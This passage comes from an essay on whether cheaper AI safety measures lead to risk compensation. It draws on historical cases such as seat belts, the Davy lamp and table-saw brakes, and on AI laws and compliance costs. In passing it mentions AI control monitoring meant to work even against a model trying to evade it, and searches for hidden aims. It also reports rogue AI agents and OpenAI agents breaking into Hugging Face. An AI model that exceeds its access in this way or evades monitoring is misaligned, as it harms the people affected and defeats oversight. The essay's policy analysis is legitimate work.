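The title overstates how much falling behind mattered. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3, enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%. This result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and only when the analysis controlled for the player's first move. When the researchers averaged over all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. The researchers also hadn't planned this analysis before collecting the data. The rival's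 last move predicted a player's choice much better. After the rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were about 1.8 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%.

The groups with different maximum risks are more useful for studying risk compensation:

| Maximum risk of a setback | Share of choices that were Unsafe | Approximate risk for a winner who chose Unsafe that often |
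|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56% | 51% |
| 60% | 56% | 33% |
| 10% | 64% | 6% |

Players chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum of 60% as with 90%. With a maximum of 10%, they chose it 8 percentage points more often. This added less than one point to the risk of a setback, while the lower maximum removed about 28 points. The riskier choices therefore offset only about 3% of the gain, compared with about a third in the two models.

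Even the 8-point difference may not be a reaction to the risk. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. After adjusting for nationality and other characteristics, they found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

The experiment applies only loosely to companies. A company has far more than £2 at stake and can study its rivals for months. It also has lawyers and a board who may object to a risky plan. The players had only two options, so they couldn't respond to a lower risk by building something more dangerous, which is the main worry with AI. A setback also hurt only the player who caused it. The tendency to copy a rival's last move seems more likely to carry over, since companies watch each other's releases closely. This could even favour cheaper safety, because a developer that sees its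 rival being careful has less reason to skip precautions.

### What would reveal it among AI developers

There is very little direct evidence on whether AI companies respond to safety measures by taking more risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence on how well the leading developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long run. Detecting this kind of risk compensation is harder than measuring how well a safety measure works, because it requires estimating what a company would have done without the measure.

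Companies' release rules can help show whether safety improvements lead them to take more risk. Suppose a company releases any model whose risk of serious harm it judges to be below 1%. If a new method halves the risk of every model, the company can release one whose risk would previously have been just under 2%. It has followed its rule, but the most dangerous model it may release is no safer than before. Under such a rule, the limit matters more than the cost of safety, so the company would have to lower the limit as its methods improved to reduce the maximum risk it accepts. If a company cites a new filter or monitoring system as its reason for releasing a model it had held back, that would be fairly direct evidence of risk compensation, though it wouldn't show whether total risk had risen or fallen.

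To test whether a free safety tool leads developers to take more risk, researchers could compare areas that the tool covers with areas that it doesn't. Faster releases after the tool appeared wouldn't be enough evidence, because AI progress might have sped them up anyway. If someone published a very good filter for biological weapons, researchers could check whether developers then cut their biosecurity testing, or released models with more dangerous biological knowledge, without making a similar change for hacking. They would need the models' test scores with the safeguards switched off and records of how long each kind of testing took. Even then, an increase in dangerous biological knowledge might only show that models had improved faster at biology than at hacking.

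Researchers would also need to count incidents, in addition to measuring their severity. The NASCAR studies could do this because every crash is recorded. If better monitoring halves the number of serious incidents per AI agent, but developers respond by running three times as many agents, the total number of serious incidents rises by 50%. A public figure for incidents per agent would still look like an improvement. The Open Secure AI Alliance's proposed exchange for incidents and near misses could help if it also collects the number of agents in use.

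Risk compensation might show up first in developers' budgets. In the calculation based on Jensen and colleagues' model, developers respond to a better safety method by cutting safety's share of their compute from 50% to 36%. A real company that did this would have a record of the cut long before any accident. Outsiders can't see those records, so a regulator would have to require companies to disclose them, or researchers would have to ask staff in confidence what happened to the money and time that a cheaper tool saved.

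## What happened when other industries gave safety technology away

AI companies keep most of the relevant records private, and those records cover only a few years. Older industries show what happens over a longer period when someone gives safety technology away. The inventors of the three-point seat belt and the miner's safety lamp let anyone copy their designs, and a nonprofit gives websites free encryption. By contrast, the inventor of a safety brake for table saws kept his patents.

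### Volvo's seat belt

In 1959 Volvo began selling cars with a seat belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, that crossed both the lap and the chest. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* says that other carmakers could use the design "without payment or claims". Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* dates this decision to 1963, by which time every Volvo had front belts. The story comes largely from Volvo, and Priceonomics points out that generosity suited a company that marketed itself on safety, but no rival seems to have disputed Volvo's account.

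Even with a free design, carmakers still had to pay for the belts and for strong points to anchor them, and drivers still had to buckle up on every trip. American carmakers made front belts standard in 1964, after several states had begun to require them, but most were lap belts. The federal government required shoulder belts in front seats from 1968, and Britain required front belts in new cars from 1967.

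Having a belt in the car didn't mean that people wore it. These approximate wearing rates for front seats come from government roadside counts:

| Country | Before | What changed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14% in 1984 | States began to require wearing in December 1984 | 42% in 1987, just over 90% now |
| Britain | 40% in 1982 | A law required wearing from January 1983 | Over 90% within months |
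| West Germany | 60% in early 1984 | The government added a fine in August 1984 | Over 90% within months |

West Germany had required people to wear front belts since 1976, but for eight years it didn't fine anyone who ignored the rule. Publicity campaigns also had limited success, according to the German patent office's *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*. A small fine then made belt use widespread within a few months, which the free design, the campaigns and the unenforced law hadn't done in decades.

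Bohlin told a conference in 1967 that his belt had reduced the risk of injury or death by as much as 75% in a study of 28,000 accidents. The American road safety agency later estimated that a lap and shoulder belt cuts a front-seat car occupant's risk of death by 45%. If people who wear belts are as likely to crash as people who don't, a 14% wearing rate prevents about 6% of front-seat deaths and a 91% rate prevents about 41%, so most of the benefit came from more people wearing belts.

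The statisticians Andrew Harvey and James Durbin estimated in 1986 that Britain's seat belt law had cut deaths by 18% among car drivers and 25% among front passengers. Deaths of pedestrians and cyclists rose, which some researchers blame on risk compensation, the tendency of people to take more risks when they feel safer.

Volvo Cars' *A heritage of safety innovations* credits the free patent with saving over a million lives. That seems to give the patent far too much credit for lives saved by the belt itself. Bohlin's American patent dated from 1962 and would have expired in 1979, five years before any state required people to wear belts. Giving it away may have brought good belts into cars sooner, but few Americans wore them during those years.

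Voluntary seat belt use can still rise a lot over time. New Hampshire has never required adults to wear seat belts, yet 70% to 80% of people there now do. They grew up with belts, and modern cars beep when someone isn't wearing one.

### The Davy lamp

Coal gives off methane, which miners called firedamp, and a candle can make it explode. In July 1815 a society in Sunderland that wanted to prevent such explosions decided to approach the chemist Humphry Davy, according to Gresham College's *Safety Underground*. By the end of October he had a lamp design he thought was safe. His later version surrounded the flame with fine wire gauze, which let in air but stopped the flame from lighting the gas outside.

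Davy refused to patent the lamp. According to Grace's Guide, mine owners preferred it to a rival lamp by the engineer George Stephenson because it was simpler and cheaper to make, while miners preferred Stephenson's because it was brighter. The owners' preference is a warning about cheap safety measures, because the owners saved money while the miners had to work with less light. The gauze also rusted quickly underground, and a rusty lamp could cause the explosion it was meant to prevent.

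The lamp was also a gas detector, which made it attractive to mine owners. Adams explains in *Humphry Davy and the Murder Lamp* that the colour and shape of the flame showed how much methane was in the air. Owners could therefore send men into places where using a candle would have been suicidal.

There is good evidence that owners did this. A parliamentary committee reported in 1835 that they were using the lamp to work seams that had been too gassy to mine. At Wallsend, near Newcastle, one seam could be worked only with Davy lamps. An explosion there killed 52 people in 1821, and another killed 102 in 1835. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, the coroner in the 1835 case told the jury that it wasn't their place to decide whether the mine should have kept working the seam.

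It is much less clear whether the lamp saved lives overall. The 1835 committee counted 447 deaths in mine accidents in Durham and Northumberland in the 18 years before the lamp and 538 in the 18 years after it, a rise of 20%. *English Mine Explosions*, a 19th-century report in Scientific American, also claimed that explosions had greatly increased since the lamp arrived. It blamed the miners, some of whom supposedly treated the lamp as a lucky charm.

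Historians critical of Davy take the rising death toll as a sign that the lamp failed, but the industry was growing. If coal output rose by 30% over the same period, deaths per ton fell by about 7%. Mines were also getting deeper, and the Pitt Rivers Museum notes that this had already made explosions more common in the late 18th century, before the lamp was invented. Deaths might have risen even faster without the lamp. But nobody knows how many of the deeper mines would have opened without it, and the early death counts are unreliable because Britain had no national system for reporting mine deaths until 1850.

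I think the evidence shows only that the lamp made a given seam safer and led owners to work more dangerous seams. Both effects were large enough that we can't tell from the totals which was bigger.

The free lamp also stayed in use longer than it should have. In 1866 The Engineer reported that about 1,000 British miners were dying each year, and suggested that the lamp's poor light was indirectly responsible for many of the deaths. A royal commission that sat from 1879 to 1886 found that the older Davy and Stephenson lamps were unsafe but still used in many mines, according to the Science Museum Group's *Safety lamp*. Better lamps existed by then. In 1887 Parliament required lamps to be safe in the air currents of the mine where they were used, and an unshielded Davy lamp often wasn't. Deaths from explosions fell a lot by the end of the century, but ventilation and inspection had improved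 too.

### Let's Encrypt

Encryption stops anyone between a website and its visitor from reading or altering what they send each other. To use it, the site needs a certificate, a small file that lets the visitor's browser check that it has reached the right site. Until about ten years ago, most site owners had to buy a certificate and install it themselves. The digital rights group EFF, Firefox maker Mozilla, and others set out to remove this obstacle.

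The certificate service Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015. Software on a website's server requests a certificate and shows that it controls the site's address, for example by placing a file there that Let's Encrypt can check. Let's Encrypt then issues the certificate, and the software renews it before it expires. Many hosting companies do this for their customers, who may never know they have a certificate.

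Automation mattered at least as much as price. StartCom had offered free certificates for years before Let's Encrypt, but website owners had to request, install and renew them by hand, and most of the web stayed unencrypted.

ISRG (2025), the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, reports that 39% of page loads were encrypted when it started. In its latest year, the number of websites it served grew from 492 million to 762 million. Let's Encrypt's own account says the encrypted share of page loads rose from below 30% to around 80% in about five years, then leveled off. The lower starting figure probably refers to an earlier date. If so, encryption was already spreading before Let's Encrypt offered free certificates, as large sites such as Google and Facebook, which could easily afford certificates, switched over.

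Browsers were also putting pressure on website owners. In January 2017 Chrome and Firefox began to warn visitors about unencrypted pages that asked for a password, and in July 2018 Chrome started to label every unencrypted page "Not secure". Let's Encrypt's yearly reviews, which use data from Firefox, make a rough comparison possible:

| Period | Encrypted page loads | Gain | Pressure from browsers |
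|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 to end of 2016 | 39% to 46% | 7 points | Little |
| 2017 | 46% to 67% | 21 points | Warnings on password pages |
| 2018 | 67% to 77% | 10 points | Warnings on every unencrypted page from July |

Encryption spread three times as fast in the year the warnings began. This suggests that the browsers deserve a lot of the credit, but Let's Encrypt also more than doubled its active certificates in 2017. Hosting companies had needed time to build the service into their products, so some of that year's gain would probably have come without the warnings. ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt, says it can't claim all the credit.

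Adoption of web encryption has plateaued, with about 95% of page loads encrypted in the United States and around 80% worldwide. Certificates are free everywhere, so something other than price must explain the difference, such as old equipment or hosting companies that never automated certificate setup.

It is harder to say how much harm the free certificates prevented, because there is no count of the password thefts they stopped. Encryption certainly made eavesdropping harder. But criminals also readily adopted free certificates, because a fake bank website looks more convincing without a browser warning, and using them did not make the criminals less hostile. The certificates also go into public logs, and Pixel Envy's *Let's Encrypt Turns Ten* describes a 2023 experiment in which automated traffic reached new test servers within seconds of their appearing there.

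### SawStop's brake

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat surface. In 1999 Stephen Gass, a physicist and patent attorney, invented a brake that sends a small electrical signal through the blade. Skin conducts electricity much better than dry wood, so touching the blade changes the signal, and the brake stops the blade within about five milliseconds. The user typically gets a small cut instead of losing a finger.

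Robert Adler, a former member of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, recounts that Gass spent several years trying to license the brake to saw makers, then started selling his own saws in 2004 under the name SawStop. The companies and SawStop blame each other for the failure to reach a deal. The Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC’s Proposed Table Saw Rule*, which argues the industry's case, says that Gass wanted 8% of the retail price of every saw with the brake. The trade group also quotes a later court document in which Gass said that his company had declined various offers to license the technology.

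Liability was an obstacle as well as royalties. Hackaday (2017) describes a 2001 meeting of lawyers who defend companies against injury claims. Gass demonstrated the brake, and then a lawyer for Black & Decker presented a hypothetical lawsuit. Gass took this to mean that if the industry adopted the brake, courts might treat every saw without it as defective. A free licence wouldn't have removed this problem. An AI company could have a similar worry if it put a strong safeguard on only one of its models.

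Some buyers paid for the brake voluntarily. Large contractors widely require saws with it, but smaller firms and home woodworkers mostly haven't adopted them, according to ENR's *Safety Commission Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Rule*. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* reports that SawStop also sold well to schools and came to lead its market segment. But its cheapest saw costs $899, and the Power Tool Institute puts similar saws without the brake at $150 to $400.

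The brake may still be worth the money. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) estimates that injuries from a typical small saw cost about $3,500 over its ten-year life, including pain and lost earnings, and that the brake would prevent 90% of that cost. Adding the brake would cost $338 to $1,210 per saw. But only about one small saw in 180 causes a medically treated injury each year, so most owners would never need the brake.

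The Commission proposed requiring brakes on all new table saws sold to consumers, and estimated the net benefit at $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. That estimate seems to assume that the brake prevents every injury. Using the Commission's own estimate of 90%, the net benefit would be about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion a year. A review that the Power Tool Institute cites found a net loss of $388 million.

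Patents complicated the proposal. Bosch had launched a saw with a different safety system, but SawStop won a patent case that blocked imports of the Bosch saw starting in 2017. SawStop's owner later agreed to let Bosch sell the saw, but Bosch never brought it back to the American market, according to NPR's *The U.S. government may finally mandate safer table saws*.

In February 2024 SawStop offered to give up its most important remaining patent, which runs until 2033. *SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2024) reports that SawStop would release the patent only when a rule requiring the technology took effect. Feldman and Dziak (2024), two commissioners who distrusted the offer, pointed out in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* that SawStop owned more than 100 patents. It had just sued another saw maker,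 Felder, over three of the others.

The Commission announced in August 2025 that it was dropping the rule and made this formal on September 29 (Federal Register, 2025). SawStop would free the patent only if the government required the brake, so its condition was never met. Opponents of the requirement used the company's patents as an argument against it.

### Guards that people take off

Table saws also come with a much cheaper protection, a plastic or metal guard over the blade. A voluntary industry standard has called for an improved version since 2010. Using the guard costs the owner nothing extra, but it can block the user's view, and some cuts are impossible with it on.

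Many people remove the new guard. The Commission cites the industry's analysis of 299 accidents, in which 35% involved saws that came with it. More than half of those users had taken the guard off before they were hurt. Emergency rooms treated about 30,100 people for table saw injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021, with no significant trend in between.

The guards may still work when people use them. In a study of 2017 injuries, the Commission found that the risk of injury was about seven times higher on saws that didn't meet the new standard. It gives this result little weight, partly because the people who bought newer saws may already have been more careful. The brake couldn't have changed the national figures much either, since NPR reports that SawStop has sold tens of thousands of saws in the United States, where about 10 million table saws are in use.

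The Power Tool Institute claims that SawStop users touch the blade nearly five times as often as other users, because they feel safer and remove the guard. The comparison is doubtful because a SawStop records contacts that barely break the skin, while users of ordinary saws mostly report serious injuries. Even if the claim were right, a brake that removed 90% of the harm from each contact would still halve the total harm.

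### Which conditions favoured uptake

These cases suggest that people adopt free safety technology most readily when it takes almost no effort and gives them a benefit they can see. They are weaker evidence that people adopt it least readily when the benefit goes to somebody else.

| Technology | What the adopter still had to pay or do | What the adopter noticed | Voluntary uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
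| Let's Encrypt | Almost nothing | No browser warning | Very high |
| Davy lamp | Buy and maintain lamps | Access to gassier coal | High among mine owners |
| Seat belt | Buckle up on every trip | Nothing, except in a crash | 14% to 40% before wearing laws |
| Saw guard | Work around it | A worse view of the cut | Many users removed it |
| Saw brake | Pay several hundred dollars | Nothing, except after a touch | Mostly large firms, schools and keen amateurs |

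Let's Encrypt had the easiest product to use and the highest uptake. Its certificates mainly benefit website visitors, whose passwords they protect, so a safety technology can be widely adopted even when it mostly benefits people other than the adopter. Browser warnings gave website owners a selfish reason to adopt the certificates, and automation meant that doing so took almost no effort.

Seat belts are more direct evidence against the second half of the guess. A seat belt protects the person who wears it, yet most Americans didn't wear one. For them, a small, certain nuisance on every trip outweighed a large benefit that most would never need, and saw guards had the same problem.

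The second half of the claim is better supported when a company makes the choice for somebody else. Saw makers would have paid for the brake and faced the lawsuits, while the benefit of fewer lost fingers would have gone to their customers. Large contractors bear some of the cost when an employee is injured, and they bought saws with the brake. Mine owners chose the Davy lamp over a brighter one that the miners preferred.

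These are only a few well-known cases, and they differ in many other ways, so the pattern is suggestive at best. It is also not direct evidence of what a free brake would have achieved, because SawStop never gave one away.

The pattern suggests that the AI safety measures most likely to spread are those developers get without doing anything, such as safe settings that are on by default in popular training software. Inspect is free, but using it takes far more effort than wearing a seat belt. A safety method that also makes the model more capable will spread more easily, as the Davy lamp did, but the added capability may lead developers into more dangerous work.

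### How AI differs

People could see that these technologies worked. Gass demonstrated his saw brake by pushing a hot dog into a spinning blade, and Volvo could compare thousands of crashes with and without belts. Some AI safeguards allow similar demonstrations. For example, testers can try to get past a filter. Methods for ruling out hidden aims in an AI system don't, so it is harder to persuade a sceptical developer to adopt them than it was to make the case for seat belts or coded locks on nuclear weapons.

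The failures were also frequent enough to count. Emergency rooms see about 30,000 table saw injuries a year, and the Commission and the industry still disagree about whether blade guards help. Nobody has a series of AI catastrophes to analyse, and if the worst fears are right, developers would not survive long enough to collect one. Developers can count smaller incidents, but a measure that prevents those might do little to prevent a rare disaster.

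The most important difference from AI is that partial uptake was good enough. When 91% of people wear seat belts, the other 9% mostly endanger themselves and the people in their own cars. If 80% of page loads are encrypted, they are protected regardless of what happens to the rest. But in the earlier example of five AI developers, perfect safety at four still left everyone with a 20% risk from the fifth.

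Uptake was also slow. The first American law requiring people to wear seat belts came 25 years after Bohlin's design, and Parliament took 72 years to restrict the Davy lamp. AI developers may have much less time. But only a few dozen companies can train models anywhere near the most capable ones, so a funder or government could offer each of them individual help, which would be impossible with every driver or website owner.

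## How lower costs change what laws and customers can demand

A developer can turn down help or tools even when they are free. But lowering the cost of a safety measure can make it easier for lawmakers or customers to insist on it, because less pressure is needed to get developers to adopt it. Seat belt laws worked partly for this reason. The belts were already in the cars, so a small fine was enough to get people to wear them.

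California's law on advanced AI models has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. If a company thinks the state has a 50% chance of catching it, the expected penalty for one violation is at most $500,000. That should be enough to make even an indifferent company publish a report, or run an evaluation that takes $100,000 of staff time. But $500,000 is far less than the $50 million that a month's delay might cost a large developer.

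### Whom the developer is trying to satisfy

In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026), Buck Shlegeris, who leads an AI safety organisation, analyses when it helps to have safety methods that sacrifice less usefulness, meaning whatever the developer wants from its AI. His model assumes a developer will give up only so much usefulness for safety. People who want more safety can improve the technology, so that each bit of lost usefulness yields more safety, or persuade the developer to give up more.

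The model fits a developer that worries about AI risk but is in a hurry, perhaps because a rival is a year behind. It also fits a developer that isn't worried but has to negotiate with staff who are and who might quit. If the company will make concessions up to some total cost, those staff will ask for the ones that reduce risk the most within that limit. In both cases, cheaper methods lead to more safety.

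The model fits badly when the developer is answering regulators, the public or poorly informed employees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will spend $2 million to quiet its critics. It could search its AI system for hidden aims or install a filter for weapons requests, for $2 million each. The search would cut the risk of a catastrophe by four percentage points and the filter by one, but the critics understand filters and have never heard of the search. The company therefore installs the filter, and would do so even if research halved the price of the search, because the search would earn it hardly any goodwill.

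Shlegeris therefore wants people to consider how easy a measure is to understand, who happens to like it, and whether outsiders can verify it, since these may matter more than its cost to the company. This is one reason he has favoured AI control, meaning safeguards such as monitoring that should work even if the model tries to get around them. Outsiders can test such safeguards by attacking them, which is much easier than checking a model's motives.

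A government could in theory set a maximum risk and let companies find the cheapest way to meet it. Shlegeris thinks this is unlikely to work. He expects companies to impose something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year, and a government that believed those numbers would do something much more drastic than argue over the limit. If a company's risk assessment showed that it met a sensible limit, he would mostly suspect the assessment.

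He has also become less enthusiastic about relying on a few people inside AI companies to implement techniques that require little sacrifice. He still expects this to reduce risk, but now puts relatively more weight on pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices.

### What the main rules require

Three sets of rules apply to the most advanced models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Companies can also show compliance by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

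| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who has the full duties | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Developers of frontier models with over $500 million in revenue | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
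| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report on each new model | Much the same | Maintain a safety framework and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 10 days for the most serious kinds |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

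New York copied its framework requirements from California, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California's law requires a company to describe how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called this "a very light-touch approach".

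### What compliance costs

The most detailed estimate of compliance costs for general-purpose models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which is based on a strict early draft of the EU's law rather than the final code. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, it assumed that five extra staff would spend three months on internal tests, at €362,500. An outside evaluation would cost about €101,000, and documentation and quality management another €360,000. The total of about €824,000 is 1.34% of the investment needed to build the model. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the total rises to about €1.4 million but only 0.07% of the investment.

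The Future Society, a nonprofit that used these figures to argue for stricter rules, assumed high Californian salaries and allowed for a second outside evaluation if the model failed the first. But it didn't count the cost of delaying a release or repairing the model. For other kinds of AI, *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* mentions a higher German government estimate of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year. That estimate is for what the EU calls high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

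Automation could make compliance paperwork much cheaper. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes automated checks of one chatbot against the AI Act. The checks reproduced every finding of a manual audit and took 18 hours instead of 72, including 14 hours that people spent reviewing the failures. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* proposes "automatability triggers", under which a rule would take effect only once AI could do most of the compliance work. This would protect small companies from rules they couldn't afford to follow, but a danger might arise before the rule meant to address it takes effect.

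Cheaper compliance would also let governments regulate smaller developers. If compliance costs $C$ and a government doesn't want it to take more than a share $x$ of a company's revenue, the smallest company it can include has revenue

$$R=\frac{C}{x}$$

If complying with a safety law costs $1 million, and lawmakers want no company to spend more than 0.2% of its revenue on compliance, the law can cover only companies with revenue of at least $500 million. If automation cuts the cost by 75%, the law can cover companies with revenue as low as $125 million under the same limit. These numbers are invented, but a lower threshold matters because a careless developer may be too small for current laws to cover.

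Some burdens of compliance would remain however good the software was. *Automated Compliance* gives the example of a rule that makes developers wait six months before releasing a model's weights.

### Cheaper rules and weaker rules

California's experience suggests that cheaper requirements pass more easily, though legislators there lowered the cost mostly by removing the expensive parts. An earlier bill, SB 1047, included annual independent audits and fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The legislature then narrowed the replacement, SB 53, to meet opposition. It dropped a requirement for audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Better safety technology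 would have made the original requirements cheaper without weakening them.

Newsom's later moves had more to do with alarm than with cost. After several incidents involving rogue AI agents, he ordered state agencies to develop safety rules that revived parts of the vetoed bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). California had also just passed two laws that set criteria for independent verification organisations and require AI auditors to register from 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A software trade group objected that national and international standards were still developing.

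OpenAI supported both auditing laws. It had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation. OpenAI extended its own monitoring in much this way after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so complying would probably cost it less than it would cost a competitor without such a system. One expert told Fortune that OpenAI's request might help it keep its lead by hindering competitors. If OpenAI published its monitoring tools, the requirement would hinder other companies less, and they would have less reason to oppose it.

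### Whether the laws changed behaviour

The laws have clearly changed what companies publish. xAI, for example, published a framework two days before California's law took effect. It is much harder to find a model that a company changed because of one of these laws.

A law that holds companies to their own promises gives them a reason to make those promises vague. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high hacking ability, and the group said the company had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune.

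Companies can also change their safety promises. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For 64% of all significant changes, including new commitments, a reader couldn't learn from the company's own account what had changed and in which direction.

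California's law doesn't seem to have improved disclosure. Companies didn't clearly disclose 60% of changes in revisions before the law took effect and 67% afterwards. The difference means little, because there were only three revisions before and five after, and AI models did much of the classifying. But the law only requires a company to publish a justification for changing its framework, which it can do without listing what it changed. Zhu recommends requiring a list of every significant change. This would take very little effort to produce and be easy to check, which are the qualities Shlegeris looks for. xAI didn't even publish an explanation of its June 2026 revision, which weakened, removed or relocated 24 commitments.

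### Open-source developers

California's law counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deploying it, so a large developer that publishes its weights has the same duties as one that doesn't. But stripping out a model's safety training takes far less computing power than the law's threshold, so doing it doesn't make a user subject to those duties. The EU's code exempts open-source developers from its transparency chapter unless their models pose systemic risk, according to interface, a European think tank.

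A 2025 California law required operating systems to ask for users' ages, which volunteer projects with no central accounts could hardly do. The state later exempted software that anyone may copy, redistribute and modify, and Colorado took a similar approach. Slater (2026) draws on these examples in *Supporting Openness & Safety* to argue that a developer's duties should match what it knows and controls. Under that principle, a law could require an open-weight developer to filter dangerous biology from its training data and test how well its safeguards withstand tampering, because it controls both before release. It would make less sense to require the developer to monitor people who run the model on their own computers.

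### Courts, insurers and business customers

Lower costs can create a legal duty even without a new law. In American negligence law, a well-known test from the judge Learned Hand treats a company as careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

$$B<PL$$

Here $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of the harm without it, and $L$ is the size of the harm. If monitoring would prevent a 2% chance of a $1 billion loss to other people, the expected harm is $20 million. Skipping the monitoring would be careless if the monitoring cost $8 million but not if it cost $50 million. In a 1932 case, Hand's court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court didn't accept this as an excuse because radios were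 cheap and reliable enough.

Courts rarely have such precise numbers, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack also relies on different law, namely the state's rules on unfair competition and public nuisance. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and didn't follow its own policies. If the state wins, other developers will have a stronger reason to keep promises they have already made.

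Insurers can also require cheap measures. Around 2021, after heavy losses to ransomware, many cyber insurers began requiring customers to use multifactor authentication, which is cheap and easy to check. AI insurance is less developed. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. An insurer that excludes this harm has no reason to reward a developer for preventing it, but a reliable, inexpensive test might persuade some insurers to cover it.

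Some evidence suggests that cloud providers put pressure on developers. *The Verge* reported in August 2025 that Microsoft had run its own tests of Grok 4 and was cautious about offering it to cloud customers after Grok's posts about Hitler. But a cloud provider can only withhold computing power or access to its customers, and xAI trains its models in its own data centres.

There is less evidence about business customers. Glassman, a lawyer writing about SB 53, advises companies that use frontier AI to review their contracts and their rights to audit suppliers, but companies may not follow this advice. A standard test would make it easier for customers to demand safety measures from suppliers, since they could ask for one score instead of employing their own safety experts.

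### Obeying the rule without becoming safer

A company may meet the letter of a rule and avoid its purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that the EU's AI Act encourages this because compliance is expensive and the penalties for open violations are heavy. Cheaper safety measures reduce the temptation only if they lower the cost of the protection itself as well as the paperwork. For example, if delaying a dangerous model for a month would cost a company $50 million, the company would still save that money by skipping the delay, even if its compliance report cost almost nothing.

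A rule can also lock in an outdated method. If a law had required separate filters for questions and answers, as in Anthropic's early design, companies would have had to keep them even after Anthropic found a cheaper design that was harder to fool. California avoided this problem by letting companies choose their methods, but that left it with much less to enforce. A compromise is to require a result, such as withstanding a certain number of hours of attack by experts, and to update the test regularly.

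Laws and customers have less influence over hostile and foreign developers. A secret weapons project won't publish a framework, and a Chinese company with no business in California has little to fear from a $1 million fine. The EU can keep a company's services off its market but can't easily stop people from downloading an open-weight model. But foreign governments can set their own requirements. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that California's law and a Chinese standards committee's framework cover many of the same dangers, including weapons, hacking and loss of control. The Chinese framework isn't binding, but if the Chinese government decided to enforce parts of it, inexpensive published tests would make that easier too.
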